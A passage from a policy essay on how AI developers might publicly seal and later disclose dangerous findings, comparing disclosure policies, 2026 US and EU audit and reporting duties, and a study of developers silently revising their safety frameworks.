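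Larkspur might go bankrupt in June. The timestamps and any copies of the ledger that outsiders had saved would survive, but the record could disappear with the company's servers. Creditors might also try to sell the attack. Maria therefore has to give outsiders an encrypted copy of the record and the pieces of its key on the day she seals it.

The protocol has no good way to handle a finding that is still dangerous on its opening date. If half the exposed pumps had no update by December, publishing the method would put patients at risk, but a bluffer would also ask for an unlimited delay. The separate fields allow a partial solution. Maria could keep the method sealed until a new date but open the severity prediction, so that hospitals know to switch off the wireless link.

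### Four disclosure policies

Supporters of open publication argue that people can protect themselves only if they know about a weakness, and that publicity pushes companies to fix it. Babbush and Neven call this the "Full Disclosure" position, though they did not follow it for Google's circuits. Gidney now favours publishing. The drawback is that attackers get the details on the same day as defenders.

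Anthropic's policy for software flaws is to publish hashes of the details it withholds, which it presents as a way to check those details once it releases them. Attackers learn almost nothing from the hashes, but defenders also have nothing to act on until the details are released.

Babbush and Neven defend zero-knowledge proofs as a way for outsiders to verify a claim "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". But such a proof works only for a claim that a program can check, and rivals learn from it that a solution exists.

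Anthropic and OpenAI chose to disclose their cryptography findings confidentially to the government. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they say they consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. But confidential disclosure leaves out many defenders. Anthropic faced this objection earlier in 2026 over Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing because the programme excluded most of them. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* adds that members of Congress had raised similar concerns. Anthropic then allowed its partners to share findings with other companies, government agencies, journalists and the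 public.

A developer can combine these policies. For an attack on cryptography that people still use, the best choice is probably to disclose the details confidentially to the people who can organise repairs and to seal the finding publicly. Publishing the hash takes almost no effort and stops the developer from changing its story. Open publication makes more sense if a repair is ready or if nobody can carry out the attack yet. A zero-knowledge proof is most useful when companies are delaying repairs because they doubt that the attack exists.

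### Audit and reporting duties at the end of 2026

The main American and European arrangements for advanced AI neither require nor forbid a developer to publish a commitment to a withheld finding.

In the United States, the newest arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as telling companies to police themselves.

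In December, the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

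Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing the auditor's job as to "monitor model safety". That could include reading a withheld discovery, but there is no mention of this in the announced commitments. The companies also choose their own auditors, which raises the concern that the auditors will serve the companies' interests.

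An executive order from June asks companies to give the government a month of access to an advanced model before releasing it, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Officials may learn about a dangerous ability through this early access, but they could miss a discovery made by a model that the company never plans to release.

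California and the EU formally require more. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that both focus on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their framework at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why it changed.

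### Safety promises that changed without notice

Zhu's study, from September 2026, tested whether readers could tell from a developer's own account what had changed in its framework. It collected 43 versions from twelve developers and compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. Those eight contained 392 material changes:

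| How the developer's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the topic, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict standard, Zhu counts the last two rows as silent, which together make 64 per cent. By that standard, developers were silent on 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", such as to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the years, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

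The 64 per cent figure depends on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. They matched much better on which changes an account had left out, so the 30 per cent figure is more secure. The study measured what readers could see, and Zhu doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything.

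The strongest case for tamper-evident records is that developers replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. Two of the replacements changed the framework materially. A timestamped hash of each version would have exposed every replacement. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document, so outsiders can't check the document's list of changes against them. A hash alone wouldn't fix that, because somebody has to keep the old text.

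Most of the silent changes were in new versions that anyone could read, and hashes would not have made those changes easier to notice. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, which would. A marked-up copy would also make changes easier to notice. Anthropic published one for a revision with five material changes. The copy showed all five, while the company's written summaries left out two.

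If developers can quietly loosen promises in public documents, they could more easily loosen the rules for findings that nobody else can read. Larkspur should therefore make its rules the first entry in its ledger and leave that entry unsealed. The rules should include the deadlines, the limits on extensions and the method for choosing reviewers. Larkspur should timestamp each later version and publish it with every change marked. Readers could then easily spot an extension that Larkspur granted itself under a new rule.
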